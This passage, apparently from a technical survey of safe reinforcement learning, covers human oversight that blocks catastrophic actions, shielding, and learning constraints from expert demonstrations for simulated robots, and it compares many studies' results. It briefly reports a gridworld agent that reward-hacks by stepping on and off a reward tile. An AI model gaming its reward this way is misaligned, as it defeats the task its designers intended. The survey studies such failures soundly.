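ρ was low only because the agent was early in training and kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. At that ratio, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous labelling.

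Catastrophes that occur only late in a game also take up a lot of the overseer's time. In Montezuma's Revenge, where walking off a ledge is fatal, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room that contains a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching it would take a person a year or more. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, which they treat as the fastest a person can go, this would take nearly 350 eight-hour days.

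Penalties can make labels scarcer. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left, beside the first of its barriers. After a few penalties for shooting that barrier, it stayed to the left of it and rarely went near the others, so the person had few examples to label there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right of the screen. Labelling then took about four hours, whereas they estimated that overseeing the whole of training would have taken 125.

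Some of the proposed remedies reduce N, for example by using a classifier that needs fewer examples or by having the person explain why an action was catastrophic. Others reduce ρ, for example with an agent that seeks out catastrophes while the person is watching. Faster learning could help or hurt, because the agent reaches new situations sooner but also stops producing violations sooner. The person could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations, but the system that calls the person back must then recognise every new danger, which is much the same problem as building a perfect blocker.

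Another proposal is to use agents that learn a model of their environment, since they might predict a catastrophe without having to cause it. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues tested a related idea in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), on a small grid where the agent must not enter the water. They trained one blocker on 1,000 labelled steps from a planner that used such a model, and another on 1,000 steps from an ordinary agent. On held-out data, the planner's blocker caught every unsafe action and the ordinary agent's caught 96%. Despite its blocker's perfect score on that data, the planner-based method still had 22 catastrophes in training, compared with 100 without a blocker. The ordinary agent had 157 with a blocker and 188 without.

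More recent work in robotics lets the overseer keep learning. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent learns when to intervene and which action to take instead, while the policy learns the task. A person can still take over if necessary.

### What blocking adds to a penalty

A block stops the first violation. It still works when the agent explores at random or has forgotten what it learned earlier, and it does not depend on the penalty weight.

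Most of this benefit comes during training. Abel and colleagues compared a blocked agent with a penalised one in a simple ball-catching game that had a speed limit. A program checked the speed exactly, so classifier error did not affect the results. By the end of training, the penalised agent's average performance was close to the blocked agent's, but its total return over training was about five times worse. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more lasting difference on a slippery grid with lava. The penalised agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, while the blocked agents rarely did. The block was again computed from an exact model.

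### Blocking without the penalty

Saunders and colleagues always combined blocking with a penalty. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), he explains that the agent should eventually stop proposing the blocked actions, and its policy should then be safe to deploy.

Without the penalty, training does little to stop the agent from proposing forbidden actions. In the earlier example, a forbidden shortcut is worth 10 points and a permitted route is worth 7. If a blocker replaces the shortcut with the permitted route, proposing either one earns 7 points, so training doesn't favor proposing the permitted route. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem action aliasing.

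With a perfect blocker that stays in place permanently, aliasing does no harm. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent trained without a penalty, behind a filter that stops all unsafe actions and no safe ones, can do as well as the best safe policy. A learned blocker makes mistakes, so it matters how many forbidden actions the policy proposes. If the blocker misses one in a thousand, a policy that proposes a million will commit about a thousand violations, while one that proposes a hundred will probably commit none.

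Removing the blocker after training shows what the policy has failed to learn. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a two-player version of the game Snake, with a blocker computed from a model of the game. An agent trained with the blocker but no penalty won 906 of 1,000 games while the blocker was in place, but only 698 without it. Adding a penalty of 100 points for each blocked action during training raised the number of wins without the blocker to 776. An agent trained without the blocker won 870.

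The penalty therefore recovered less than half of the loss, probably because a blocked agent rarely gets into serious trouble and so has little practice at getting out. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found a similar pattern with three simulated robots crossing an area with obstacles. Robots trained with a computed filter but no penalty for its interventions collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. Adding such a penalty, along with a reward term that discouraged approaching obstacles, reduced this to 44.0%, but only 11.4% of the robots then reached their goals.

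One remedy is to remove the block gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the block with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent increasingly experiences the penalties. This allows some violations, so it is unsuitable where even one is unacceptable.

Gadipudi and colleagues avoid those violations by generating artificial near-collision states and training the policy to copy the filter's response to them. Combined with a learning method that uses only the actions the filter let through, this eliminated collisions in the same test, and 93.4% of the robots reached their goals. Their filter can calculate a correct answer for almost any state. A learned blocker could also label artificial states, but its labels would be least reliable in states unlike its training data, which the method is meant to cover.

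## Learning a constraint from demonstrations and transferring it to other robots

An overseer who blocks dangerous actions supplies examples of both violations and permitted behaviour, but often the only data are recordings of an expert who obeys the rule. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover the rule from these recordings. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) used this method to train constraint classifiers for simulated robots, then reused what one robot's classifier had learned to train robots with different bodies or tasks.

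They illustrate the idea with two bridges. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches a goal, and the quickest way crosses the lower bridge. In the real world a lion occupies that bridge, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there on reward alone takes the lower bridge. But the expert's detour gave up reward, which suggests something was wrong with the shorter route.

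This inference requires knowing the task reward. Otherwise, the expert might have taken the upper bridge simply because it paid more.

### What a detour says about the rule

The method starts from the maximum-entropy model, in which an expert chooses permitted trajectories at random but favours those with high reward. The probability of a trajectory τ is:

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) × 1(τ) / Z

Here r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, and 1(τ) is 1 if every step is permitted and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) over all permitted trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the expert favours reward. When β is 0, the expert picks a permitted trajectory at random, and when β is very high, it almost always picks the best one.

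Suppose β is 1 and the expert again chooses between a shortcut worth 10 points and a route worth 7. With no rule against the shortcut, the expert would take the 7-point route only about 5% of the time, so ten recordings that all show this route would be extremely unlikely. If the shortcut is forbidden, the expert takes the 7-point route every time, so a rule against the shortcut explains the recordings much better.

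If there is also a third option worth 0 points, the expert would choose it less than once in a thousand attempts once the shortcut is forbidden. The recordings therefore look much the same whether or not a rule forbids the third option. Demonstrations mainly provide information about violations that would have earned the expert more points. This matters for transfer because a robot with a different task may gain from a violation that would not have benefited the expert.

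Scobee and Sastry (2019) applied this model directly in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of the demonstrations. It needs a model of the environment, and it considers candidate constraints one by one, which is impractical for a robot whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously.

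### Replacing the list with a classifier

Anwar and colleagues replace the indicator 1(τ) with a neural network, ζ (zeta), which scores each state and action between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the step is permitted, which reverses the convention in earlier sections, so the cost of a step is 1 − ζ. A trajectory's score, ζ(τ), is the product of its steps' scores. A single step that scores near 0 therefore rules out the whole trajectory. Scores slightly below 1 also compound over many steps, so a thousand steps that each score 0.99 have a product of about 0.00004.

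Training adjusts the network's parameters to maximise the log of the demonstrations' probability, averaged over demonstrations:

L = average over demonstrations of [β r(τ) + log ζ(τ)] − log Z

Z is now the sum of exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) over all trajectories. To find the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters, note that the reward term does not depend on them and drops out. The gradient of log Z is the gradient of Z divided by Z. Since the gradient of ζ equals ζ times the gradient of log ζ, each trajectory in this term has a weight of exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z. That weight is the trajectory's probability under the current classifier, so the term is an average over the behaviour of a policy that obeys the classifier. Writing ∇ for the gradient:

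∇L = average of ∇log ζ(τ) over demonstrations − average of ∇log ζ(τ) over the policy's trajectories

Each update therefore raises the scores of what the expert does and lowers the scores of what the policy does. In the bridge example, the first policy crosses the lower bridge and the expert does not, so that bridge's score falls and the next policy avoids it. As the policy's behaviour approaches the expert's, the two averages cancel and the classifier stops changing.

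Maximising this probability alone would forbid too much. Ruling out something the expert never did cannot make the demonstrations less likely, and it usually makes them slightly more likely. Taken to the extreme, the best explanation is a rule against everything except the demonstrated behaviour. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a regulariser, a term that favours few constraints:

−δ × sum of (1 − ζ(τ)) over demonstrations and the policy's trajectories

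The constant δ was 0.5 or 0.6 in the experiments. Because every score below 1 now adds a penalty, the classifier should flag behaviour only when doing so makes the demonstrations sufficiently more likely. However, the sum includes only trajectories from the expert or the policy, so in states that neither visited, the score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

### The training loop

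The policy maximises the task reward minus a penalty on the cost 1 − ζ, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. Although the constraint is meant to be hard, the network's output ζ never reaches exactly 1, so no policy could have zero cost. Anwar and colleagues therefore allow a very small average cost.

In theory, the policy also receives a bonus for acting randomly, which makes its behaviour match the maximum-entropy model. The published settings list this bonus as zero in every experiment, so the trained policies only approximate the distribution assumed in the derivation.

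Training a new policy after every change to the classifier would be slow. Instead, the algorithm updates the classifier several times using behaviour from the same policy, and corrects for the mismatch by giving each step an importance weight:

ω = new ζ(s, a) / old ζ(s, a)

The old and new policies are trained on the same task reward, so in the model their probabilities differ only because of the classifier. If a step's score has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2, the algorithm gives it a quarter of its former weight. This assumes Z has barely changed, which is true only while the two classifiers are similar.

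The algorithm therefore stops updating the classifier once the old and new policies differ too much. It uses the importance weights to estimate a limit on their KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The complete loop is:

1. Train the policy on the task reward minus the current classifier's penalty.
2. Collect trajectories from the policy and compute their importance weights.
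3. Update the classifier, raising scores on the demonstrations and lowering them on the weighted trajectories, while the regulariser pulls all scores towards 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to ten times, stopping early if the estimated divergence passes its threshold.
5. Return to step 1.

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on one of their robots without importance weights, without early stopping, and without either, and found that it needed both to work well.

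### Results on the original robots

Anwar and colleagues trained each agent in a simulator that gave no information about the constraint. They measured its reward in a version that ended the episode at the first violation, and counted violations per step in the ordinary simulator.

The simplest test, LapGridWorld, examined reward hacking. An agent is supposed to drive clockwise around a track and earns 3 points whenever it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar. An agent trained on reward alone steps on and off one of these tiles and earns more than the expert, who drives around the track. The method learned the intended behaviour from one demonstration of 200 steps. The agent could only move clockwise or anticlockwise, so the rule it had to learn was simple.

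The other two tests used simulated robots. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner rewarded for the distance it covers in either direction, and Ant is a four-legged robot rewarded for moving away from its starting area. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, so the researchers forbade every position with x below −3. The classifier had to learn this boundary from 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant.

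Anwar and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives. One was an ordinary binary classifier, trained to separate the expert's trajectories from those of the agent. The other was a discriminator in the style of generative adversarial imitation learning. To make the comparison fairer, they kept the known task reward and added the log of the discriminator's score:

r + log ζ

This penalty is about 0.7 points at a score of 0.5 and 4.6 points at 0.01, and grows without limit as the score approaches zero.

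On all three tasks, the discriminator and the full method performed equally well and reached the expert's level. The ordinary classifier did much worse. These results give little reason to prefer the full method, which is more complicated, to the discriminator.

### Results on new robots

Anwar and colleagues then used the constraint learned from Ant to train two other robots, Ant-Broken and Point. Ant-Broken is an Ant with two of its four legs disabled. Point is a simple robot that earns reward for moving anticlockwise around a circle of radius 10 units. About 40% of that circle lies in the forbidden region beyond x = −3, so Point's reward function gives it an incentive to enter that region.

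With the constraint from the full method, both robots reached the expert's level. With the discriminator's constraint, neither broke the rule, but both earned less than an agent trained without any constraint. They also earned less than that agent with the ordinary classifier's constraint. The unconstrained agent's reward was itself low, because its episodes ended as soon as it crossed the boundary. Anwar and colleagues concluded that the discriminator and the ordinary classifier had forbidden too many states and actions.

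Counting violations alone would have made the discriminator look perfect, so a transfer test has to measure task reward as well.

The discriminator's failure makes sense because it can learn to flag whatever the expert doesn't usually do. If the expert Ant usually walks away from the start in one direction, the discriminator can flag every other direction without hurting an Ant that does the same task, because imitating the expert already earns a high reward. But Point has to move in a circle, and a constraint that permits only the Ant's usual path blocks almost all of that circle.

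The full method may have avoided this because its regulariser favours few constraints, but Anwar and colleagues never removed the regulariser to test that explanation. The two methods also differ in how they update the classifier and weight the penalty, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

The Point result also depended on the researchers' choice of inputs. Most of Ant's 113 state variables describe its own body and have no equivalent in Point, so the researchers trained a new classifier on only Ant's x and y coordinates and transferred that one. This classifier could not learn a constraint based on how Ant moves its legs, but choosing its inputs required knowing in advance that the rule concerned position. For a rule such as "do not grip fragile objects too hard", the right inputs would be less obvious.

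### When the constraint depends on the robot

A constraint that fits the original robot perfectly may still be wrong for another. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue that demonstrations show where failure becomes unavoidable, rather than where it occurs. A skilled driver never hits a tree, and also never drives towards one too fast to stop in time. Recordings of that driver look the same whether the rule forbids only hitting the tree or also forbids every state from which a collision is certain. The classifier learns the larger set, which control theorists call a backward reachable tube.

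The size of this set depends on the vehicle. A truck with weak brakes must stay farther from the tree than a sports car, so a constraint learned from the truck keeps the car unnecessarily far away. Transfer from an extremely agile vehicle is safer, because the constraint learned from it covers little more than the tree itself, and a truck trained with it can learn its own stopping distance. But if the constraint is learned from a car that needs even a moderate margin, the truck will add its own stopping distance to that margin and will also be too cautious.

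Qadri and colleagues tested this on two versions of a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The less agile version had lower limits on speed and turning, and the constraint learned from its demonstrations covered a larger area. They point out that earlier experiments mostly used agile robots, for which the difference is hard to see. If a healthy Ant can stop almost immediately, its constraint lies close to the real boundary, which would make Ant-Broken a relatively easy case for transfer.

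Their proof also helps to explain why learned constraints can be too broad. In the ideal case, a classifier assigns an infinite cost to any state that the unconstrained policy visits and the expert never does. This is correct only if the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally. A few dozen demonstrations of one task leave out many safe states, which would then also get an infinite cost. Demonstrations of several tasks cover more of the safe states.

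As one remedy, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a separate constraint from each of several robots and forbidding only what all the constraints forbid, but they did not test this. Collecting the demonstrations could take a lot of work. Learned rewards raise a similar problem. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward by choosing which dynamics to collect them from next.

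A learned boundary can be too strict or too loose. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) tested a related method that learns from fixed recordings instead of a simulator. They told it that the constraint was a single threshold on x, so it only had to estimate the value. The true threshold was −3 for both robots. The method estimated −1.23 for HalfCheetah, which forbids the safe ground between −3 and −1.23. For Ant it estimated −3.99, which permits forbidden ground between −3.99 and −3.

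### Chance, imperfect experts and the need for a simulator

The formula for trajectory probabilities holds only in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. If wind can push a robot across a boundary, the expert may violate the constraint by chance. A hard constraint is then a poor fit, because even the best policy can rarely reduce the chance of a violation to zero.

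Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) learn a soft constraint in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*. Their algorithm alternates between finding the best policy under the current cost function and raising the cost of the policies found so far, while keeping the expert's average cost within the limit. They prove that an idealised version of the algorithm ends with the expert's policy. The practical version simplifies a step, so this guarantee no longer holds.

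Moderate randomness may do less harm than the theory suggests. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added random noise to the movements of simulated robots and found that the methods generally still worked until the noise became large. With some methods, the robots broke the rule less often because the noise led to stricter constraints.

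They also tested demonstrations in which the expert sometimes broke the rule. On HalfCheetah, inverse constrained reinforcement learning was the most robust of the methods they compared, but its performance dropped sharply when 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. The discriminator was particularly vulnerable, perhaps because it treats everything the expert does as behaviour to imitate.

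The method also needs an environment where the policy can break the rule during training, since the classifier learns by comparing the policy's behaviour with the expert's. Zhang and colleagues avoid this need by learning a model of the robot's movement from the demonstrations and using it to predict the results of small changes to the expert's actions. If a change would have earned more reward, the expert presumably had a reason not to make it, so the classifier learns to flag it. On five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with these classifiers had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with the earlier method for fixed recordings. The approach assumes that the expert is close to optimal, because otherwise the change may be an improvement the expert overlooked.

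### Repeating the comparison with the discriminator

Liu and colleagues also compared the method with the discriminator on a wider set of tasks, including the same boundary at x = −3. The table gives the average reward before any violation and the share of test runs with at least one violation. The two highway tasks use recordings of real traffic.

| Task | Rule | Reward, full method | Violations, full method | Reward, discriminator | Violations, discriminator |
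|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | x at least −3 | 3,020 | 40% | 3,480 | 0% |
| Ant | x at least −3 | 8,550 | 0% | 7,210 | 0% |
| Walker | x at least −3 | 127 | 19% | 28.4 | 0% |
| Swimmer | x at most 0.5 | 63.7 | 88% | 578 | 42% |
| Pendulum | x at least −0.015 | 1.02 | 73% | 0.85 | 100% |
| Highway, speed | At most 40 m/s | 0.97 | 31% | −19.3 | 14% |
| Highway, distance | At least 20 m | 2.15 | 41% | −17.0 | 19% |

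Agents trained with the discriminator had fewer violations than those trained with the full method on five of the seven tasks, while the full method earned more reward on five. On the highway, the discriminator's agents had low violation rates but drove very poorly. Its penalty can therefore be too broad even before transfer, for the agent it was trained with.

The full method did not reliably keep agents within the boundary either. On HalfCheetah, where it had matched the expert in the original experiments, 40% of runs now contained a violation. The ordinary binary classifier, which had done much worse than the full method in those experiments, earned 12,000 points on Ant with no violations. The methods' rankings seem to depend heavily on the task and the implementation.

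*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) tested the method on four tasks with 40 human demonstrations each. On a task whose only rule was to stay inside a boundary, the method reduced the average cost from 409 to 34 with one group of settings. On a task with several obstacles, the same settings reduced the cost only from 57 to 43, and the reward fell from 26.7 to −0.5. With other settings, the agent kept most of its reward on the obstacle task, but its cost was 63, compared with 61 without a constraint. The human demonstrators had a cost of zero on every task. The method's early success with a single straight boundary may therefore be weak evidence that it can learn more complicated rules.

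### A simpler method that does as well

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) question whether the method needs a separate constraint. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. Since the task reward is already known, it only has to learn the missing part, a penalty.

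The full method solves three nested problems, searching for a cost function c, a penalty weight λ and a policy that maximises r − λc. A cost of 1 with a λ of 5 has the same effect as a cost of 5 with a λ of 1. If the network can output costs of any size, it can learn the product λc directly, without a separate search for λ. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the problems with and without λ have the same optimal value whenever multiplying an allowed cost function by a positive number gives another allowed cost function. A classifier with scores between 0 and 1 does not meet this condition, because its largest possible cost is 1.

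They tested two versions on the five robot tasks in the table, with five training runs per task. The basic version limited the learned cost to between 0 and 20. The improved version replaced that limit with a term that keeps the cost low on the expert's behaviour. It also used separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, and regularly reset the last layer of a network to help it adapt as the cost function changed.

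Hugessen and colleagues combined the results from the five tasks and compared the methods on four summary statistics, such as the mean and the median. The basic version had significantly fewer violations than the full method on three of the four, and its rewards were generally higher, though not always significantly. The improved version had significantly higher rewards on all four statistics and significantly fewer violations on three. They tuned only the cost function's learning rate for each task, and tried just two values.

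On HalfCheetah, the improved version and the full method both kept violations near zero even when 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. The improved version earned more reward in each case, but the difference was statistically significant only at 20%. The discriminator earned no reward before its first violation.

The simpler method's advantage may come partly from its reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). The full method used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt the full method with SAC, it performed poorly, so they could not compare the two on equal terms. Results also varied widely between runs. They conclude that the simpler method is competitive, but not that it is always better.

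Hugessen and colleagues did not train a second robot with a penalty learned from the first, so their experiments also leave open whether the penalty transfers. They argue that it transfers as well as the constraint would, because it is the same constraint multiplied by a number, and a new robot can be trained with a new λ. But many different penalties can explain the same demonstrations, and they may assign different costs to states that the original robot never reached. Anwar and colleagues' discriminator matched the full method on the original robots and failed only on the new ones. The improved version may face a similar risk, since it keeps costs low only on the expert's behaviour and lets them grow everywhere else.

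## Learning one constraint from demonstrations of several tasks

A household robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) learn a shared constraint like this more precisely by training a classifier on demonstrations from experts who do different tasks in the same environment under the same rule. Only the task changes here, whereas the previous section moved a learned constraint to a different robot. The problem goes back to *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), which gives the example of a car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going.

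### What one task leaves undecided

Suppose a robot moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, on the map below and earns more reward for making fewer moves. The expert knows that square A2 is forbidden, but the learner isn't given this constraint.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start | Forbidden | First goal |
| B | | | |
| C | | | Second goal |

The expert reaches the first goal in four moves, through B1, B2 and B3. Crossing A2 would have taken only two, so there must be a rule against A2. The expert also never enters C1, C2 or C3. But any route through row C takes at least six moves, so the expert would avoid those squares with or without a rule.

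Eight constraints fit the recordings, because each of the three squares may be permitted or forbidden. The narrowest forbids only A2, and the broadest forbids every square the expert did not visit. A classifier trained to separate the policy's behaviour from the expert's tends towards the broadest. A policy that acts partly at random occasionally enters every square, so flagging a square the expert avoids always improves the separation. A robot trained with the broadest constraint could never reach a goal in row C. A constraint that permits C2 could also be wrong, because the recordings would look the same if C2 were forbidden.

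Adding a recording of the second task, in which the expert goes through B1, B2 and C2 to C3, eliminates the six of the eight constraints that forbid C2 or C3. Of the two that remain, one forbids only A2 and the other forbids both A2 and C1. A demonstration whose goal is C1 would distinguish between them.

### Training the classifier against several policies

Kim and colleagues describe the method as a game between a classifier and a set of policies, one for each task. Write C(π, c) for the average total cost of policy π when classifier c supplies the cost. The classifier is chosen to maximise:

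sum over tasks k of [C(π_k, c) − C(expert_k, c)]

Flagging what the policies do raises this sum, and flagging what the experts do lowers it. Each policy maximises its own task reward while keeping its learned cost at or below zero. Training alternates between the two sides:

1. For each task, train a policy on the task reward minus λc, with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each task.
2. Choose the classifier that maximises the sum over all policies trained so far, minus a regulariser that keeps it from changing abruptly.
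3. Repeat, and at the end keep the classifier that does best on validation data.

On the small map, suppose the first task's policy enters C2 in 10% of its attempts. With only that task, flagging C2 adds 0.1 to the sum. In the second task, suppose the expert always crosses C2 and the policy crosses it in 60% of its attempts. Flagging C2 then adds 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for that task. Across both tasks, flagging C2 changes the sum by −0.3, so the sum is higher if the classifier doesn't flag it. Flagging A2 still raises the sum, because no expert goes there.

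### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues prove that, for a single task and with enough rounds, one of the learned classifiers leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and has almost no more cost under the true constraint. This holds even if the classifier doesn't match the true constraint, but only for the task in the demonstrations.

Recovering the constraint exactly takes far more data. The proof by Kim and colleagues requires as many different optimal experts as there are combinations of state and action, which would be 36 for nine squares with four moves each. The constraint must also reduce the reward each expert can earn, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery unnecessary, since the classifier only has to be right where a task's reward might lead the policy.

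They therefore prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The number of tasks needed is of the order of:

log(|F|/δ) × (2T)² / ε²

Here |F| is the number of candidate constraints, T is the number of steps in an attempt, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and ε is the allowed error. On a new task, the policy's true cost then exceeds the expert's by at most 3εT on average, plus a term that shrinks with more rounds of training. Its reward is at most 2εT lower than the expert's.

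With 100 steps and an ε of 0.1, the bound permits 30 units of extra cost per attempt, where each step adds at most 1. Even so, the factor multiplying the logarithm is 4 million. The theorem shows that more tasks help, but it doesn't justify relying on only ten. It also covers only the average over tasks, so a policy could still behave badly on a rare kind of task.

### Results with one task and with ten

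Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task version on the four-legged Ant robot, once with a speed limit and once with a diagonal boundary. They specified in advance which inputs mattered and that the constraint was linear. After ten rounds, the classifier's error was 0.006 for the speed limit and less than 0.001 for the slope of the boundary. An adaptation of the 2018 method had errors of 0.246 and 0.311. On the boundary task, the adaptation's policy had a total cost 1,958 higher than the expert's, while the new method's was 134 lower. The adaptation replaced the 2018 method's way of finding high-reward trajectories, which is impractical for tasks this long. The comparison therefore mainly shows the benefit of updating the classifier against new policies instead of fitting it once.

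The multi-task test used a maze of 100 squares, 36 of them walls. Ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside one incurred a cost of 1. Each of the ten tasks had its goal in a different square of the right-hand column. The table compares four ways of using the demonstrations, with counts taken from the published maps. All four classifiers flagged every wall.

| Training data | Permitted squares flagged, of 64 | Goals flagged, of 10 |
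|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 |
| Ten separate classifiers, average score | 16 | 6 |
| Ten separate classifiers, highest score | 33 | 10 |
| One classifier trained on all ten tasks | 0 | 0 |

Combining separately trained classifiers failed because each one had learned to flag squares that its own expert had no reason to visit. In joint training, a visit by any expert makes the classifier less likely to flag that square, whatever the task. Averaged over the ten tasks, the policies trained with the joint classifier matched the experts in both reward and violations.

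All ten goals were in the training data, however, so the experiment does not measure behaviour on unseen tasks. A correct map of the walls should also work for other goals in the same maze, but Kim and colleagues did not try any. The maze is also a better test of the classifier than of a policy trained against it, because a planner chose the route and separately trained controllers carried out the moves. *ILCL* (2025) tests transfer for a different kind of rule, about the order in which events happen, by training new policies with the learned constraints in 18 randomly generated environments.

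### When the demonstrations leave gaps

Demonstrations from several experts can still leave parts of the map unexplored. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated two kinds of expert on a 6 × 6 grid. One preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, but neither could enter water. The algorithm received 20 recordings, with no information about which expert had made each one or what each expert preferred. It correctly flagged the water as forbidden, but also flagged ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited. Both experts were heading for the same corner, so their different preferences added only limited coverage.

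One response is to choose the tasks deliberately. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) generates several constraints that fit the existing demonstrations, then picks start and goal positions for the next demonstration, which should reduce uncertainty about the true constraint.

Another approach, used in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, is to treat a policy as safe if its behaviour is a blend of demonstrated behaviours. The method therefore doesn't require knowledge of each expert's goal. It guarantees safety if the demonstrations are safe, and in a driving simulation the learned constraints transferred safely to different tasks and environments. Kim and colleagues object that a policy limited to such blends may get very little reward on a new task.

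### Treating the policy's behaviour as unlabelled

Additional tasks supply more examples of permitted behaviour, but none of these methods has labelled violations. If the expert is optimal, a trajectory that earns more than the expert's must break the rule somewhere, though most of its steps may be permitted. On the small map, the two-move route to the first goal contains the start, A2 and the goal, and only A2 is forbidden. Labelling the whole route as a violation therefore gives the classifier two wrong training labels out of three.

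Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning General Continuous Constraint from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, label the expert's states as permitted and treat the policy's as unlabelled. They assume that every permitted state has the same probability f of coming from the demonstrations rather than the policy. A classifier trained to tell the two sources apart, with high scores for the expert's states, then outputs:

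score = f × probability that the state is permitted

The cut-off should therefore be 0.5f instead of 0.5. If f is 0.4, a state that scores 0.3 has a 75% chance of being permitted, although the usual cut-off would forbid it. The user has to estimate f, and the assumption fails wherever the policy uses a permitted route that the expert rarely takes.

Peng and Billard's classifier could forget that an area was forbidden once the policy stopped going there, much as the game-playing agents in earlier sections forgot dangers. In each round, they therefore stored the lowest-scoring half of the flagged states and reused them later. Without this memory, the learned constraint's accuracy fell twice during training on a task with a rectangular obstacle. They also kept λ fixed, because changing it could have made the policy oscillate, which would have affected the classifier's training data.

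Peng and Billard also reran the original HalfCheetah experiment by Anwar and colleagues, in which a policy trained with an ordinary binary classifier had earned much less reward than one trained with the full method. The two learned constraints were about equally accurate. The binary classifier gives a score of about 0.5 to states that both the expert and the policy visit, so some cost always remained and the Lagrange multiplier kept rising. When only scores below 0.2 counted as violations, the multiplier settled and the reward reached the full method's level. On this robot, at least, the difference in reward came from how the penalty entered training, not from what the classifier had learned.

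A later version, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024), no longer needs the assumption about f. The method takes trajectories that earn more reward than the demonstrations and labels as violations mainly the states that are farther than a user-chosen distance from every demonstrated state. If that distance is close to zero, the method again forbids nearly every state the expert did not visit.

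They measured accuracy as overlap, the size of the region that is both flagged and forbidden divided by the size of the region that is either. For an unknown speed limit on a simulated robot arm, the overlap was 0.87 and the policy broke the limit on 3.5% of steps. With the method of Anwar and colleagues, the overlap was 0.77 and the policy broke the limit on 28.1% of steps. When the arm had to avoid tall cylinders, the classifier flagged 94% of the forbidden region and the policy entered that region on fewer than 1% of steps. But slightly more than half of the region it flagged was permitted. This did little harm on the original task, though it could keep the arm from reaching a new goal close to a cylinder.

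Peng and Billard tested a limited form of transfer. An arm that had learned to avoid four cups also avoided them after the researchers moved its starting points and goals. They illustrate this result but don't report a failure rate. They also used the constraint to steer the arm directly, so the test doesn't show whether a new policy trained with the constraint as a penalty would be safe.

### Turning the classifier into a safety filter

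Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use a variant of Kim and colleagues' classifier to label data for a second network, which approximates a control barrier function. This function is positive or zero in a safe region, and every state in that region has at least one action that keeps the robot inside it. An action filter can use the function to decide which actions to replace.

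The filter requires the set of states from which the robot can still recover. Qadri and colleagues showed that a constraint learned from demonstrations ideally marks the states where failure has become unavoidable, so the remaining states form this set. Yang and Sibai sample trajectories from a controller that does the task but ignores safety, label the states with the learned classifier, and train the second network on those labels.

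They assume that the robot's equations of motion are known and that the expert departs from the unsafe controller only for safety reasons. If the expert departs from it for any other reason, the learned constraint is too broad. The table compares filters trained on the classifier's labels with filters trained on the true labels.

| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, learned labels | Success, true labels |
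|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D robot | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
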